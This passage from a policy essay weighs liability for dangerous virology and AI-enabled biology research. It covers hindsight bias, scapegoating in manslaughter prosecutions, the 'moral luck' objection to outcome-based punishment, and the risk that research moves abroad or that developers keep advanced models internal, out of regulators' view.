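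Hindsight bias hardly matters under strict liability, because nobody has to decide whether the defendant was careful. It is a problem in negligence cases and a worse one in manslaughter trials, where a wrong verdict can send someone to prison. Prosecutors can reduce it by relying on what people wrote before the accident, such as the virologists' risk assessment, or by charging the breach of a specific rule.

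The risk of scapegoating comes mainly from criminal law. Prosecutors need an individual to blame, and the easiest person to convict may be whoever last operated the equipment, as with Uber's safety driver. Even people who are cleared on appeal, like the L'Aquila scientists, can live for years with a manslaughter conviction. Civil suits carry less risk of scapegoating because families usually sue the employer, which has more money. Prosecuting the organisation first, under a law like Britain's or Canada's, would solve part of the problem, although a company can still dismiss a junior employee to show that it has acted.

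### Punishment that depends on luck

Suppose that two laboratory heads ignore identical written warnings. In one laboratory a worker catches the virus and 40 people die. In the other, a worker breathes the same air and stays healthy. Under the Model Penal Code the first could go to prison for ten years for manslaughter, while the second has committed a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem "moral luck" in 1976. The objection has three premises:

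1. People deserve punishment only for what they can control.
2. Both laboratory heads controlled the same things and made the same choice.
3. The deaths depended on chance once that choice had been made.

If all three premises are true, the two deserve the same punishment. Most people accept the second and third in a case like this, so the disagreement is about the first. Some philosophers reject it and hold that a person who has killed 40 people is more blameworthy than one who has not, however similar their choices.

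David Lewis, another philosopher, proposed a different defence in 1989. He compared the law to a lottery in which two equally guilty offenders run the same risk of a heavy penalty, and only the draw differs. If judges held such a lottery openly, it might at least treat the offenders equally. Lewis was not sure that it would be just, and few people would want to live under it. It would also deter laboratories poorly, because a pandemic is so unlikely that a ten-year sentence amounts to an expected nine hours in prison.

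A better answer is to narrow the gap by punishing serious endangerment more heavily, as England's public nuisance offence already does. Prosecutors would still find it harder to interest a jury in a case where no one was infected.

Luck is a much weaker objection to compensation than to punishment. If an accident kills 40 people, somebody has to bear the loss, and making the careless laboratory bear it instead of the families does not imply that its head is more blameworthy than an equally careless head whose laboratory harmed no one. Punitive damages are harder to defend, because they are a form of punishment and also depend on an injury having occurred.

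### Research that moves abroad or out of sight

If liability in one country makes research too risky for the people doing it, they may do it elsewhere. If the new laboratory were less careful, liability would have increased the danger, even to the original country, because a virus that escapes abroad can spread there. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) describes how one company may supply an AI model, another the biological material and a third the laboratory. Part of such a project could move to a country with weaker rules even if the rest stayed.

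The best-studied example involves funding, not liability. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated that American output in the field then fell 35% to 40% below what they would have expected without the restriction. Most of the gap closed within a few years, partly because American scientists worked with foreign partners. Some of the work had evidently moved abroad, although most of the scientists stayed. Moving a high-containment laboratory would be slower and much more expensive than sharing cell lines with a colleague in another country.

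Moving abroad may not free a commercial AI developer from liability. Developers can rent computing power in many countries, but they also want American and European customers, and a company that sells in a country generally has to answer to its courts for injuries its products cause there. Liability constrains state laboratories and military programmes much less, because they need no foreign customers and may have immunity in foreign courts. Criminal penalties are also hard to enforce across borders, because most countries will extradite a suspect only for something that is also a crime under their own law.

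Developers can hide a model more easily than they can move it. Kierans and colleagues cite a warning that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where outside regulators cannot see them. If liability began only when a company released a model, companies would have an incentive to keep their most dangerous models internal. A rule that also covers internal testing and use removes that incentive, but enforcing it depends on inspectors or whistleblowers who can find out what a company is running.

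The risk that researchers will move abroad or hide their work is an argument against every kind of liability, and equally against licensing or a ban. It is a reason to seek similar rules in the few countries that have frontier AI developers or high-containment virology laboratories. If a country acts alone, the risk is a reason to choose penalties that a careful laboratory can be confident of avoiding, because that laboratory then has little reason to leave.
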